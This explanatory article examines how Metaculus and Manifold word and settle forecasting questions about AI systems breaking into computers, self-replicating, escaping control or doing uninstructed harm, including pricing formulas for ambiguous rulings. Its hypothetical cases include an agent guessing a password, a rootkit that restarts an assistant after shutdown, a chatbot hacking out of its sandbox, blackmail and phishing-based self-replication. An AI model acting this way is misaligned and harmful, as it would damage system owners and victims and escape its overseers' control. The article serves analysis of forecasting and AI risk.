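# How Metaculus and Manifold have worded and settled questions about rogue and escaping AI

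## How questions are written and settled on the two platforms

Metaculus and Manifold are websites where members of the public forecast future events. A user writes a question with a definite answer, other users estimate how likely each answer is, and someone later records the outcome, which determines the forecasters' scores or winnings. The questions cover elections, wars, science and business, and since 2023 some have been about whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system will slip out of human control by breaking into someone's computer, copying itself onto other machines, or doing harm that nobody told it to do. People usually say that such an AI "went rogue" or "escaped", but neither phrase has an agreed meaning, which makes it hard for whoever settles the question to choose between YES and NO.

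On Metaculus, each forecaster enters a probability, and the site publishes the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Manifold is a prediction market, where users buy and sell shares in an answer with play money called mana (Ṁ). A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the answer is YES and nothing if it is NO, so a price of Ṁ0.40 amounts to a 40% chance. Someone who believes the chance is 60% will buy at Ṁ0.50, expecting to gain Ṁ0.10 a share, and the buying pushes the price up. Manifold users call a question a market.

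### The parts of a question

A title such as "Will an AI go rogue before 2030?" (an invented example) does little to define what would count as YES or NO. The resolution criteria below it specify what must happen, by when and on what evidence, for each answer. The question's author often adds fine print to try to cover edge cases, such as whether a laboratory test counts or whether a company's own blog post is sufficient proof. The resolution is the final recorded decision.

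Many questions also have a background passage with context and links. On Metaculus, the resolution criteria should make sense without this passage, and they take precedence if the two conflict, though an administrator may need the background to understand some older questions.

Forecasting stops on a question's closing date, but the question may resolve much later. The resolution date in a Metaculus listing is often only an estimate, and the binding deadline is the one in the question's text. Metaculus' *Question checklist*, as it stood in March 2025, told question writers to use absolute dates, since someone reading the question ten years later may not be able to work out what "in the next 100 years" meant. On Manifold, closing a market stops trading but does not resolve the market. Its creator, the user who wrote it, can reopen it and change the closing date.

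Yes/no questions are the simplest form. A date question asks when something will happen, and forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates, usually with the option of assigning some to "later than all of these". Metaculus uses the date on which events met the criteria, even if the proof comes out later. If a break-in took place in June and the company disclosed it in September, the date would be June, unless the question's text makes the disclosure the event. If the text names only a month and gives no rule for choosing the day, Metaculus uses the midpoint of the month.

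On Manifold, the creator of a question with several answers chooses whether their probabilities must add up to 100% or are set independently. A Metaculus question group is a set of separate yes/no questions on one page, and their probabilities don't have to add up to 100%.

### Who decides on Metaculus

Any logged-in user can propose a question to Metaculus, but moderators reject many proposals and edit the rest for clarity and sourcing before publishing them. According to a November 2024 version of Metaculus' *Question writing*, the site's policy was to reject any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to settle, unless it was important enough to justify the effort.

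That limit is tight for AI incidents, because finding out whether a program entered a server without permission can take a forensic team weeks. An author who wants approval therefore has reason to tie the question to something an administrator can look up, such as a company statement or a report in a major newspaper. The question then measures what gets reported, so an escape that a company kept secret would not count.

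Only administrators resolve questions on Metaculus. Moderators cannot, and authors cannot reserve the right to resolve their own questions. Administrators normally rely on a third party's publication or use their own discretion. Forecasters may argue for a particular resolution in the comments, and Metaculus asks them to report potential conflicts of interest.

A Metaculus administrator can resolve a yes/no question as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. Ambiguous is for questions that are worded clearly but whose facts are unclear. It might apply if two newspapers contradicted each other about whether a model copied itself and the laboratory would not comment. Annulled is for questions that fail to cover what is known to have happened. It might apply if the laboratory published complete logs showing that the model copied itself only to a second machine inside the company, and the criteria did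 not cover internal machines. Forecasters receive no score in either case. Metaculus introduced annulment in April 2023 and until then used Ambiguous for both.

Metaculus compares a question's criteria to a contract. If two people read the text carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, any firm ruling penalizes one of them unfairly. Administrators follow the written text where they can find a reasonable reading of it, and void the question where they cannot.

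Two of the traps that Metaculus describes apply directly to questions about rogue AI. The first is asking about an event that has already happened. A question about whether Facebook would introduce a certain feature before 2026 resolved as ambiguous because Facebook had introduced it before the question opened, which the author did not know. A question about the "first" AI to do something runs the same risk if an older case might come to light. The second trap is a lopsided burden of proof. If showing that an event occurred takes strong evidence or a lot of research, the question leans towards NO from the start. Metaculus tolerates that as long as the text makes clear how the question could resolve either way. It objects when the question has no way to resolve NO, because the only realistic outcomes are then YES and annulment.

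Administrators can clarify a question while it is open, but they do so sparingly because a clarification can badly hurt the score of someone who forecast under the old reading. They are most willing to clarify when the question is new, when its criteria contradict each other, or when they can add detail without changing the meaning much. They require stronger evidence for complaints made after a question closes if nobody raised the problem earlier. They can also change a resolution if they find it was wrong given the information available at the time.

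Metaculus may use a Resolution Council for questions it considers potentially in the top 1% by impact. The council is a person or group, identified in the question's criteria, with authority to pick the answer that fits best. This suits AI questions because much of what people want to know about AI is hard to word exactly. Many entries in *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of candidate questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, are worded to be settled by such a council, provided someone can find one willing to do the work.

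The LessWrong page *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* reports that most vague proposals need heavy editing before Metaculus will run them, and that many questions still end up ambiguous.

### Who decides on Manifold

Manifold started from the opposite idea. In the launch post, James Grugett and his cofounders Stephen and Austin described it as a Twitter for prediction markets, where anyone can create a market and the creator decides how it resolves. The creator may also trade in it. Grugett has defended this arrangement as opt-in, since traders who dislike how someone rules can stop betting in that person's markets.

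At first, Manifold users could not appeal a market's resolution. Manifold's *Community FAQ* (September 2022), compiled by the user Isaac King, answers "Nothing" to the question of what happens if a creator resolves a market wrongly or never resolves it. In an undated FAQ, apparently from the site's early years, Manifold wrote that staff would generally intervene only in exceptional circumstances, that resolution was irreversible, and that creators could cancel a market by resolving it N/A. By April 2026, Manifold still intervened only in exceptional cases, but it could re-resolve a market after abuse, a wrong ruling or a technical failure, and only moderators and staff could resolve a market to N/A.

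Manifold's undated page of rules for moderators sets out what counts as exceptional. Under these rules, a creator is "active" if they have bet, commented or made a market in the past two weeks.

| Situation | What moderators may do |
|---|---|
| The answer is obvious and the creator is inactive | Resolve the market |
| The answer is obvious and the creator is active | Tag the creator in a comment, then resolve after a day without a reply |
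| Something has arguably met the criteria, but nobody is sure how to read them | Press the creator for a ruling, for a couple of months if need be; failing that, resolve if three out of three moderators agree; failing that, N/A |
| The creator's ruling is wrong and everyone agrees that it is | Correct it and warn the creator |
| The creator's ruling is doubtful but defensible | Comment, and leave the ruling alone |
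| The creator profits heavily from an ambiguous ruling | Warn the first time; for fraud or a repeat, correct the ruling or cancel the market, and report the creator |

The "doubtful but defensible" row matters most for rogue AI. Moderators must leave a ruling in place if someone can defend it, even poorly. A borderline incident meets some clauses of a question and arguably fails others, so a creator can almost always defend a ruling in either direction. This makes the creator's word close to final in the cases that traders fight over. In 2025, a separate dispute arose over how far creators should follow the letter of their criteria and how far they should follow their own sense of what they were asking.

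Under Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, creators should clarify criteria that are too vague or that events have made outdated, and should not exploit technicalities in their own markets. Moderators may cancel a vague market if its creator becomes inactive. In serious cases, they can bar a user from creating, editing or resolving markets, a penalty listed in Manifold's *Mod Powers*.

Some creators publish standing rules so that traders know how they will settle questions. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, the blogger Zvi promises to overrule a data source that is egregiously wrong, says he resolves questions N/A only as a last resort, and warns that his judgment is final on questions he has said he will settle subjectively.

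A creator who thinks neither YES nor NO is fair can resolve the question to a percentage, which Manifold now labels PARTIAL and older pages label PROB. At 75%, each YES share pays Ṁ0.75, so people who bought YES below that price gain and people who bought above it lose. Resolving to N/A cancels the question and returns everyone's mana. It also takes back the profits of traders who had already sold, which tends to surprise them.

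A site might take away creators' option to cancel a market because they could use it to make bets they can't lose. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, the user dreev imagines someone who creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on YES. If aliens land, the creator wins. If they don't, the creator starts a debate about whether "aliens" meant extraterrestrials, concedes that the wording was unclear, and cancels the market.

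Manifold has its own way of passing clarifications to traders. When a creator answers a question in the comments, an AI tool may add the answer to the bottom of the description as a dated line, labelled as an AI summary of a creator's comment. The tool was fairly new in February 2025, when the user FranklinBaldo created Manifold's *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update* (2025). Two such lines appeared in the description on 14 February, one stating that only comments made before the closing time would count and the other that the market could resolve to a percentage. He resolved it at 50%. This was a joke market with seven traders and is weak evidence about the tool in general, but if it is at all typical, a trader who reads only the description will miss rulings the creator has already made.

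AI can also write the criteria. By March 2026 creators had a button that generated a description, and a user pasted a sample of its output into Manifold's *Should LLM generated market description text be clearly labeled?*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The sample begins with a stray sentence about searching for information, runs straight into the heading for the criteria, and then describes the question as inherently subjective. Another user, Eliza, advised against betting when the creator has not thought the question through, because these descriptions often contradict themselves and creators then "correct" them in the comments, sometimes moving the probability a long way. A dispute of this kind arose in an early 2026 market about an AI agent.

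### What a price means when the ruling is uncertain

All of this affects how to read a number on either site. People tend to take a price of 40% on "Will an AI escape?" as a 40% chance that an AI escapes. It is a 40% chance that somebody will enter YES. The two come apart whenever a borderline incident is possible, and the gap takes one line to write down:

price = P(clear event) + P(borderline event) × P(ruled YES if borderline)

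P stands for probability. A clear event is one that anyone would count as YES, and a borderline event is one where a borderline incident, but no clear one, has occurred by the deadline. If neither occurs, the question resolves NO, and that outcome adds nothing to the price.

In a hypothetical market, traders put the chance of a clear escape at 10% and the chance of a merely borderline one at 50%, and they think the creator would rule YES on a borderline case 60% of the time. The price is then 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.40. Only 0.10 of that comes from the chance of a clear escape. The other 0.30, three quarters of the price, depends on how traders expect the creator to rule on a borderline case.

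If the creator then comments that he means to be strict, traders might lower their estimate of the chance that he would count a borderline event from 60% to 20%. The price would halve from 0.40 to 0.20 (0.10 + 0.50 × 0.20), even though nothing had happened in AI. A different market could also stand at 0.40 with a 38% chance of a clear event, a 4% chance of a borderline one and a 50% chance that its creator would count a borderline one (0.38 + 0.04 × 0.50). Its price would match the first market's original price, but a clear event would be almost four times as likely. If the deadline has passed with only a borderline incident, P(clear event) is zero and P(borderline event) is one, so the price depends only on how traders expect the creator to decide.

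Percentage resolutions and cancellations change the calculation slightly. For a percentage resolution, the percentage that traders expect replaces the chance of YES, so a creator certain to resolve at 60% yields the same price as one with a 60% chance of ruling YES. Cancellation returns the stake, so traders can ignore the cases that end in N/A, and the price becomes the chance of YES divided by the chance that the market is not cancelled. In the invented example, suppose the creator would resolve a borderline case YES 60% of the time, N/A 20% and NO 20%. The chance of YES is still 0.40, but the chance of N/A is 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10, so the price rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.44. Much the same applies to Metaculus forecasters, because ambiguous and annulled questions earn no score.

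In the comments under dreev's essay, experienced traders discuss what to do when a market looks badly mispriced but they may have misread the question. Asking the creator can give the answer away to everyone else, so one trader bets without asking, on both the question and the chance of having read it correctly, and accepts the loss when that reading is wrong. Another user suggests opening a side market on whether the original will resolve N/A, which would at least put a separate price on part of the judge's behaviour. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, an ambiguity does less harm to forecasters when it is less likely to arise. Good fine print lowers that probability, which is P(borderline event) in the formula.

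### Three kinds of event

Human extinction, the outcome that worries people most, makes a poor question. Manifold gives "Will all humans die by AI" as its example of a market that can never resolve, presumably because nobody would be alive to resolve it YES, and moderators may exclude such markets from the site's rankings. Question writers have instead asked about three kinds of lesser events, all of which the word "rogue" can describe.

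Unauthorized access occurs when an AI enters a computer system that neither the AI's operator nor the system's owner allowed it to enter. If a criminal tells an AI to break into a bank's computers, that is ordinary hacking using AI as a tool, because the criminal, who is the operator, allowed the entry.

An AI self-replicates when it makes working copies of itself on other machines. It self-exfiltrates when it moves its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) or its running instance out of its operator's control. Leaking other data, such as emailing a customer list to a stranger, does not count as either.

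The broadest kind is harmful acts that nobody instructed, which can qualify without a break-in or copying. For example, an AI that runs a shop would qualify if it cheated customers to raise revenue and nobody had told it to cheat.

The same incident can clearly count as YES for one question and NO for another. For example, an AI being tested in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, might find a flaw, get onto the internet, read a file on a stranger's server and stop. It would have gained unauthorized access, but it would not have copied itself, and its weights would never have left the company's machines. Whether it did harm would depend on what the file was and how the question defines harm. If researchers instead told a model to copy itself to a second machine in the same sandbox and it succeeded, it would have replicated, but on instructions and while still under their control.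 The answer would then depend on the question's rules about tests.

The evidence needed to settle these questions also differs. The owner of a server that was broken into may have logs, and can publish them without the AI company's consent. An outsider could in principle find a copy of an AI running on somebody else's machine. It is harder for outsiders to establish whether anyone instructed a harmful act, because the evidence is in the prompts and records of the people who ran the system, who may have reasons not to share them.

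## The first questions, to the end of 2023: break-ins and harm nobody asked for

By the spring of 2023, forecasters on both sites were asking whether an AI would break into a computer or do harm that nobody had requested. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and the more capable GPT-4 in March, and programmers had begun connecting such models to software that let them take actions as well as answer questions. Two questions from this period stayed open for years: Metaculus question 16014, about unauthorized access, and a Manifold market by the user vluzko, about any public "rogue AI" incident. Metaculus also had a question about blackmail and a related one, open to forecasts for less than a month, about harm from programs such as Auto-GPT.

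### The text of Metaculus 16014

Metaculus 16014 is a yes/no question on whether an AI system will "be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access to another computer system" before 2033. It was probably submitted before question 16860 opened on 14 May 2023, since Metaculus seems to number questions in order of submission.

Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* is a copy of the question for Manifold traders, with a background passage. According to the passage, people should track "goal-oriented independent thought and action" in AI systems, especially actions that a system's creators might not have predicted and that most people consider wrong. It describes a 2018 attack in which an AI controlled a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, in an attempt to flood a website with traffic. The attack gave a hacker access to data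 on more than 3 million users of TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The passage adds that nobody had yet reported an AI doing something similar "independently (ie. without human guidance)".

The TaskRabbit case helps the question avoid asking about something that has already happened. Without it, a forecaster could have argued on the first day that AI-assisted hacking had already occurred, so the answer was YES.

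The words in brackets are also the only explanation of "independently" on the Manifold page. The page has the title and three paragraphs of background, and it links to Metaculus without reproducing the resolution criteria or fine print. Those criteria override the background and could set a stricter or looser test, which a trader would see only by following the link.

Most of the title's conditions are easy to meet. Any AI system counts, however weak or obscure, and the title sets no minimum for damage, so reading a single file would be enough. On a literal reading, "another computer system" could be a second server belonging to the AI's own developer, as long as the AI had no permission to use it. The words most likely to cause a dispute are "independently" and "reported".

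### "Independently"

Suppose an online bookshop gives an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) a list of 500 textbooks and tells it to find out what competitors charge for them. One competitor keeps its wholesale prices behind a login page. While nobody is watching, the agent guesses the password, which it wasn't told to do, then copies the prices and finishes its list.

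Whether this agent acted independently depends on which kind of human involvement the word excludes. No human ordered or steered the break-in, but the agent broke in to complete a task that a human had set, and someone could call that guidance. The table compares this case with three others, also invented, under three readings of "independently".

| Case | Nobody ordered a break-in | Nobody guided the AI during the break-in | The break-in served no task that a person had set |
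|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker directs an AI step by step | No | No | No |
| A thief tells an agent to rob online shops, starts it and goes to bed | No | Yes | No |
| The bookshop's agent guesses a password to complete its price list | Yes | Yes | No |
| The bookshop's agent completes its list, then breaks into a bank for no reason that anyone can find | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column would make a YES very hard to reach, because people run agents to get tasks done and most break-ins would happen during a task. It also fits badly with the forecasts on the question, which were above 90% on Metaculus in late 2024.

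The first two columns support different answers about the thief. A YES is defensible under the phrase "without human guidance", since the thief was asleep. But the background passage is about actions that an AI's creators might not have predicted, and the thief predicted this one. The 2018 case also counts against a YES, because the passage presents it as an example of AI helping a human hacker, though it gives no details about how closely the hacker was steering the AI.

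Agents that somebody releases on purpose were therefore a serious weak point in the wording, because anyone with a grudge and access to a capable model could release one. Neither the title nor the background mentions them, and by 20 April 2025 nobody had raised them in the comments on the Manifold version. In the only exchange there, a user asked why a question about 2033 closed in 2030 and was told that this matched the closing date on Metaculus.

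Later question writers were more explicit. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, a copy of a Metaculus question about an AI that scams someone, requires confirmation that the AI was "not explicitly instructed" to do so, which rules out the thief's agent. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* requires the AI to be in real-world use and act "on its own initiative". But another Manifold question, about self-replication, apparently allows a person to release the AI deliberately, as long as they then leave it alone. Its fine print disqualifies an AI that needed a signal from its human operator to keep replicating "after its initial escape or release".

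The phrase in the 2023 background, "without human guidance", was still in use in September 2026, when PolitiFact's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* used it to describe a real attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### "Reported"

The title of 16014 requires a report but doesn't specify who has to make it. Suppose the bookshop's competitor finds evidence of the break-in in its logs. If it tells nobody, the break-in can't count, however independent the agent was. If it describes the break-in on its blog, that is a report in the ordinary sense of the word, as is a newspaper article. A screenshot from an anonymous social media account is arguably one too.

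The condition also doesn't require the report to be true. If a newspaper reported an AI break-in and the competitor then discovered that the intruder was a former employee using an old password, not an AI, the condition would still literally be met. An administrator would presumably not want to resolve the question YES on a false report, but would have to find support for that in the criteria or use discretion.

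The word "reported" also affects the deadline. Suppose the agent guessed the password in December 2032 and the competitor disclosed it in March 2033. "Be reported [...] before 2033" seems to require disclosure before the deadline, which suggests NO. A forecaster arguing for YES could reply that "before 2033" describes when the AI gained access.

Some Metaculus questions from the same period use a stricter phrase. In *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*, dschwarz and will_aldred asked about a theft "widely" attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. One company's blog post would not meet that standard, and a story the victim had withdrawn would probably fail it too. Metaculus' *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023) uses the same phrase. It opened on 23 May 2023 and resolved NO at the end of 2024, when its community prediction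 was 0.5%.

In mid-September 2024, dschwarz and will_aldred's theft question stood at 8% and 16014 at 91%. A month later, the theft question had fallen to 5% and 16014 had risen to 95%. The theft question required a loss of more than $10 million and had only months left to run, while 16014 required no loss and had eight years, so it would be a mistake to attribute the gap to the difference between "reported" and "widely attributed".

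Manifold's question on restricted systems also limits who can do the reporting. If the evidence is a news story, it must come from an outlet of the standing of Reuters or the BBC and relay the findings of bodies that the question specifies. This protects against rumours, but a truthful account by the owner of a small server might never count.

### What the high forecasts imply

A 25 June 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023) lists question 16014 as related and still shows it at 95%. The Manifold version, with 40 traders, was at 88% on 20 April 2025. Forecasters were much less sure that it would happen soon. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) was a version that opened on 9 December 2024 and covered only the rest of that month. Its community prediction was 5%, and it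 resolved NO.

It might seem that a question with two such uncertain words could not deserve 95%. The formula for prices given earlier shows what a forecaster would have to believe. Call the chance of a clear event *c*, the chance of a merely borderline one *b*, and the chance that an administrator rules YES on a borderline event *r*. For a forecast of 95%,

c + b × r = 0.95

A clear event and a merely borderline one can't both be the outcome, so *b* is at most 1 − *c*. It follows that

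r ≥ (0.95 − c) / (1 − c)

If the forecaster thinks a clear event has only a 50% chance, *r* has to be at least 0.45 ÷ 0.50, or 90%, and it can be that low only if they are certain that a borderline event would occur if no clear one did. If the chance of a clear event is 80%, *r* can be as low as 0.15 ÷ 0.20, or 75%. So a person who forecast 95% expected either a clear event or a lenient ruling. Some forecasters may have expected the first and some the second.

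### vluzko's "rogue AI" market

Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* was open by 2 April 2023, when vluzko added an update to it. It resolves YES if it becomes public that a major AI caused, or tried to cause, significant harm without having been trained to cause harm. A break-in is one way to qualify.

The incident must normally become public, but vluzko may also count one that he or she hears about privately, if the law allows using the information to resolve the market. An incident kept secret might therefore settle this market, though it could never settle 16014, and traders would have to take vluzko's word for it.

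vluzko gives three examples that would count:

- A computer assistant writes and installs a rootkit (hidden software that keeps control of a machine) that switches the assistant back on if anyone turns it off.
- A large chatbot produces output that allows arbitrary code to run on the servers underneath it. vluzko describes this as the chatbot hacking its way out of the box, while warning that the phrase suggests more planning than a language model may be capable of.
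- A chatbot "with the ability to follow through" blackmails users with information that they have given it.

The condition in vluzko's blackmail example excludes empty threats, and an AI had already made one. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft's Bing AI told the Australian professor Seth Lazar in 2023, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Most people weren't very worried, because they knew it couldn't. A trader might still have argued that the threat was an attempt at harm.

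That argument had some basis, because vluzko promised to interpret "attempts" liberally. Many models do not have goals or plans in any meaningful sense, so a strict reading would have excluded nearly everything they did. If a language model started telling people not to install security updates on their phones, vluzko would count it, even though the model was not carrying out a plan. Such advice is dangerous even from a chatbot that can only produce text, because users can act on it.

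The first of two non-examples limits this by excluding cases where ChatGPT occasionally gives dumb advice that would be harmful if followed. But advice to skip security updates is also dumb and harmful if followed, so the difference must be in the pattern of advice. "Occasionally" suggests scattered mistakes, while "started advising" suggests that the model has begun to push people in one direction. A chatbot that gave the bad advice to one user in 100,000 would presumably fall under the non-example, and one that gave it to everybody who asked would count. vluzko doesn't set a threshold between the two.

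### Why the student's AI does not count

In the second non-example, a graduate student deliberately trains an AI to break out of toy sandboxes, and it then breaks out of a real one. vluzko excludes this even if the real sandbox is the one around EC2, Amazon's service for renting computers, because "the question is about spontaneously developing harmful goals". An AI does not qualify just because it turns out to be much more capable than its maker intended.

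The reasoning depends on the difference between what an AI is trying to do and what it is able to do. The student's AI tries to get out of sandboxes because the student trained it to, so only its skill is surprising. If the student had trained it to sort photographs and it had broken out to find more storage space, its aim would also have been surprising, and the exclusion would not apply.

The market is about AIs that acquire harmful goals without anyone intending it, however dangerous the incident. An AI loose on Amazon's servers may be a bigger safety problem than a chatbot with bad opinions about phone updates, but it doesn't count if someone gave it its harmful goal on purpose.

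### "Not trained to cause harm"

The bookshop's agent meets this condition if it runs on an ordinary general-purpose model, whose maker trained it to be useful to customers. The incident would then count if copying a competitor's price list is "significant" harm, a word vluzko doesn't define.

The thief's agent is harder to classify. Suppose it runs on the same model and steals enough for the harm to be significant. Nobody trained the model to cause harm; the thief told it to. vluzko's test mentions training but not instructions, so on a literal reading the theft counts. But the harmful goal came from the thief, and the explanation attached to the second non-example is about goals that arise spontaneously, which suggests NO. A copy of vluzko's description from 12 July 2025 contains no ruling on such a case. A trader sure that AI-assisted crime would become common could reasonably have bought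 YES on the literal reading, and lost if vluzko settled the question by its purpose.

The condition is even harder to apply when training includes hacking. Suppose the model's maker had trained it on thousands of break-in exercises so that it could help companies find holes in their own networks, and the bookshop's agent used those skills to take the price list. The maker meant no harm, but the student with the toy sandboxes may have meant none either, and vluzko excluded that AI because it was doing what its training had taught it to do. By that standard, the bookshop's agent might be excluded too. The opposite view is that the student trained an AI solely to escape, while the maker taught a general-purpose model a skill, and using that skill to steal was the model's own contribution. The same training could count as the source of the ability or of the goal, and the wording gives no way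 to choose between them.

### Which AIs are "major"

In the update of 2 April 2023, vluzko explained that "major AI" meant an AI close to the state of the art, regardless of how popular it was. GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude counted at that time, and Google's Bard "possibly" did. vluzko added that other AIs might qualify, including some that were not public, and that the market was not restricted to language models.

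GPT-3.5 was already a generation behind GPT-4, so a model can count as "close" without matching the best systems. The best systems keep improving, so a model that qualified in 2023 could be too far behind to qualify a few years later. If an old, cheap chatbot did serious damage in 2028, traders would have to compare it with the best systems of that year. The title of Metaculus 16014 has no such condition.

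The market stood at 89% in the July 2025 copy, with 44 traders. Manifold's version of 16014 had stood at almost the same level, 88%, three months earlier, although the two have quite different requirements. For vluzko's market, the AI has to be near the state of the art and the harm has to be significant, but a failed attempt is enough and the AI doesn't have to break into a computer. A small break-in by an obscure agent could therefore settle 16014 but not vluzko's market, while a leading chatbot that campaigned against security updates could settle vluzko's market but not 16014.

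### Auto-GPT and blackmail

Auto-GPT, a program that appeared in spring 2023, takes a goal from a user and repeatedly prompts a language model, feeding back the results of each step so that the model can plan and act with little supervision. People called a language model run in such a loop an "agentized LLM". Metaculus question 16860 asked when someone would first report that such a system had "been used to do significant real-world harm".

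"Used to do" implies that a person is using the AI. The thief's agent fits easily if the harm is significant, since the thief used it to steal. The bookshop's agent fits less well, because the bookshop was using it to compare prices. The title's wording therefore favours almost the reverse of what "independently" favours in 16014.

Forecasting opened on 14 May 2023 and closed on 10 June, after which the 43 forecasters could not change their forecasts. Their median date for the harm was 5 May 2024, with half of their probability between 30 November 2023 and 13 January 2025 and only 4.3% after 30 December 2026.

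The question was still awaiting resolution in the copy of 25 June 2025, more than a year after the median date. This doesn't rule out that harm had occurred, since Metaculus had scheduled the resolution for 1 January 2027 and the status line doesn't show whether an administrator had considered and rejected any incidents.

Metaculus also paired the question with *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* (2023), so that people could forecast the date of the first harm separately for a YES and a NO on self-improvement. The self-improvement question resolved NO, in line with a community prediction of 1% from 226 forecasters. Metaculus' *When will agentized-LLMs first cause harm?* (2023) displays the pair with a median of 11 May 2024, and the pair was still awaiting resolution on 31 August 2025. This shortened title drops "used to do", and readers could easily take "cause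 harm" to mean that the AI had to act without orders.

The blackmail question is whether somebody will report, by the end of 2028, that an AI system has "successfully blackmailed someone" for more than $1,000. Metaculus had it at 78% on 20 October 2024 and at 80% the following June. The title requires success and a minimum sum, so it is stricter than vluzko's example of the blackmailing chatbot, which requires neither. But the title leaves out the word "independently". If a criminal picks the victims and has an AI write the letters, most people would call the criminal the blackmailer. But if the criminal starts an agent that finds the victims, threatens them and collects the money, it becomes more natural to say the AI did it, even though it acted on orders.

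The scam question in the *AI Warning Signs* series closes that gap by excluding explicit instructions. Its minimum loss is lower, at $500, and its deadline is a year later, but an undated copy on Manifold stood at only 60%. The exclusion may explain some of the difference, but it's unclear how much, because the copy had nine traders, was on a different site, and concerned scams instead of blackmail.

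The condition that a case be "reported" is also hard for blackmail to meet. A victim who pays is usually paying for silence and has good reason not to tell a newspaper. The successful cases that the question requires are therefore the least likely to come to light, unless the police catch somebody, the AI's operator publishes its logs, or the blackmailer takes the money and releases the secret anyway.

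## Questions of 2024 and early 2025: self-replication and power-seeking

In 2024, some forecasters asking about self-replication wanted to know when an AI model would be able to copy itself onto other machines, and others asked whether an AI would actually spread across other people's machines. A model may have the ability and never use it, because its developer keeps it contained or because it never has a reason to try.

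A laboratory can test for self-replication in an afternoon by putting a model in a sandbox with a second machine, telling it to copy itself, and checking whether the copy runs. A success means less if the testers did much of the work, since running a ready-made copying script is far easier than finding a server, getting into it and installing a working copy there. The owners of infected machines can report an outbreak without a laboratory test, but question writers have to decide beforehand how many machines count as an outbreak and how much human help would disqualify it.

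If the definitions and deadlines match, an outbreak can't be likelier than the ability:

P(outbreak) = P(ability) × P(outbreak, given the ability)

A forecaster who sees a 90% chance that a model will be able to self-replicate by 2030, and a 50% chance that such a model would escape and spread, should give the outbreak a 45% chance.

### Questions about the ability

One approach is to tie the question to a published test. In March 2024, *AI Benchmarks Series* (christian, 2024) announced Metaculus questions on how the top models of 2025 would perform on technical benchmarks. Metaculus had prepared the questions with a student AI safety group at Harvard. One subject was "autonomous replication and adaptation", which roughly means an AI's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and cope with obstacles.

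Metaculus question 28134, *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024), mentions no test in its title, so much depends on how "capable" and "autonomous" are interpreted. It opened on 12 September 2024. On 28 February 2025, it had two forecasters and a median of 5 November 2026. They put half of their probability between December 2025 and October 2027 and 0.1% after the start of 2066. By 14 November 2025, there were three forecasters, the median had moved earlier, to 13 May 2026, and nobody had commented. With so few forecasters, one newcomer can shift the median that far even if nothing has happened in AI. The May date has since passed, and there is no known ruling on the question.

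A Manifold market took its wording from an interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that AI models might become able to "replicate and survive in the wild" "anywhere from 2025 to 2028". According to This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able*, he was drawing an analogy with the biosafety levels of virology laboratories, which set stricter precautions for more dangerous germs.

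The creator of Manifold's *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates* avoided having to define "survive" or "the wild" by having the market resolve YES on a public claim that AI models had "sufficiently met this condition". The description lists Amodei and any of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta as sources for such a claim, with no "and" or "or" to show whether both were required. Amodei could arguably have supplied both at once, since he runs Anthropic.

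This makes the market easy to settle, but the outcome may depend little on what AI can do. Even if a university had recorded a model running on rented servers for a month and paying its own bills, the answer would have been NO unless somebody on the list said the condition was met. Google is not on the list, so an announcement from Google wouldn't have been enough either. But if Amodei had exaggerated on a podcast, the answer would have been YES. One trader wrote that the condition about Amodei was "the only reason I'm not betting it down to zero". The trader was evidently betting on what Amodei might say, and assumed that his statement alone would be enough.

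According to the description, the market would resolve NO on 1 January 2026 if nobody had made the claim by then. The creator's actual resolution is unknown.

### Metaculus 31330: fifty devices

Metaculus question 31330, *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet like a computer*, resolves YES if, according to credible sources, an AI system based on an LLM or another foundation model (a large general-purpose model) replicates itself onto 50 or more devices before 2030. The question had no forecasts on 19 January 2025, and by the end of that month Manifold had a copy with the full criteria.

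A student could write an AI agent that emails a tempting link to strangers and installs a copy of itself on the computer of anyone who clicks. Each copy would then send emails of its own. Four clauses in the question's resolution criteria determine whether this would count.

The agent must not rely on continued human control. The victims' clicks don't prevent a YES, because a person who falls for a trick isn't controlling the agent. The agent may also send stolen passwords back to the student. But the outbreak doesn't count if each copy waits for the student's go-ahead before it spreads, because the fine print rules out any system that needed "an intentional signal from a human operator" to keep replicating after its escape or release. If the student could have sent commands but the agent would have spread without them, the question can apparently still resolve YES.

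The agent counts whether someone releases it on purpose or by accident. This settles the case of the thief who goes to bed, which the wording of question 16014 left open. The student's motive also makes no difference.

At least one copy must have been "live" and have replicated in turn. If the student's own machine sent out 50 copies and they all lay dormant, the count would be 50 but the question would still resolve NO. For a YES, someone would have to trace at least one chain from the original to a copy to a copy of that copy, which probably means examining infected machines.

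The clause about ownership is the hardest to read. It requires at least 10 of the devices to belong to "a different individual or corporation", without saying different from whom. The example in brackets helps. If one company owns 41 of exactly 50 infected devices, that isn't enough, but one more infection outside the company would be. With *n* infected devices, of which the largest owner has *m*, the rule appears to be

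n ≥ 50 and n − m ≥ 10

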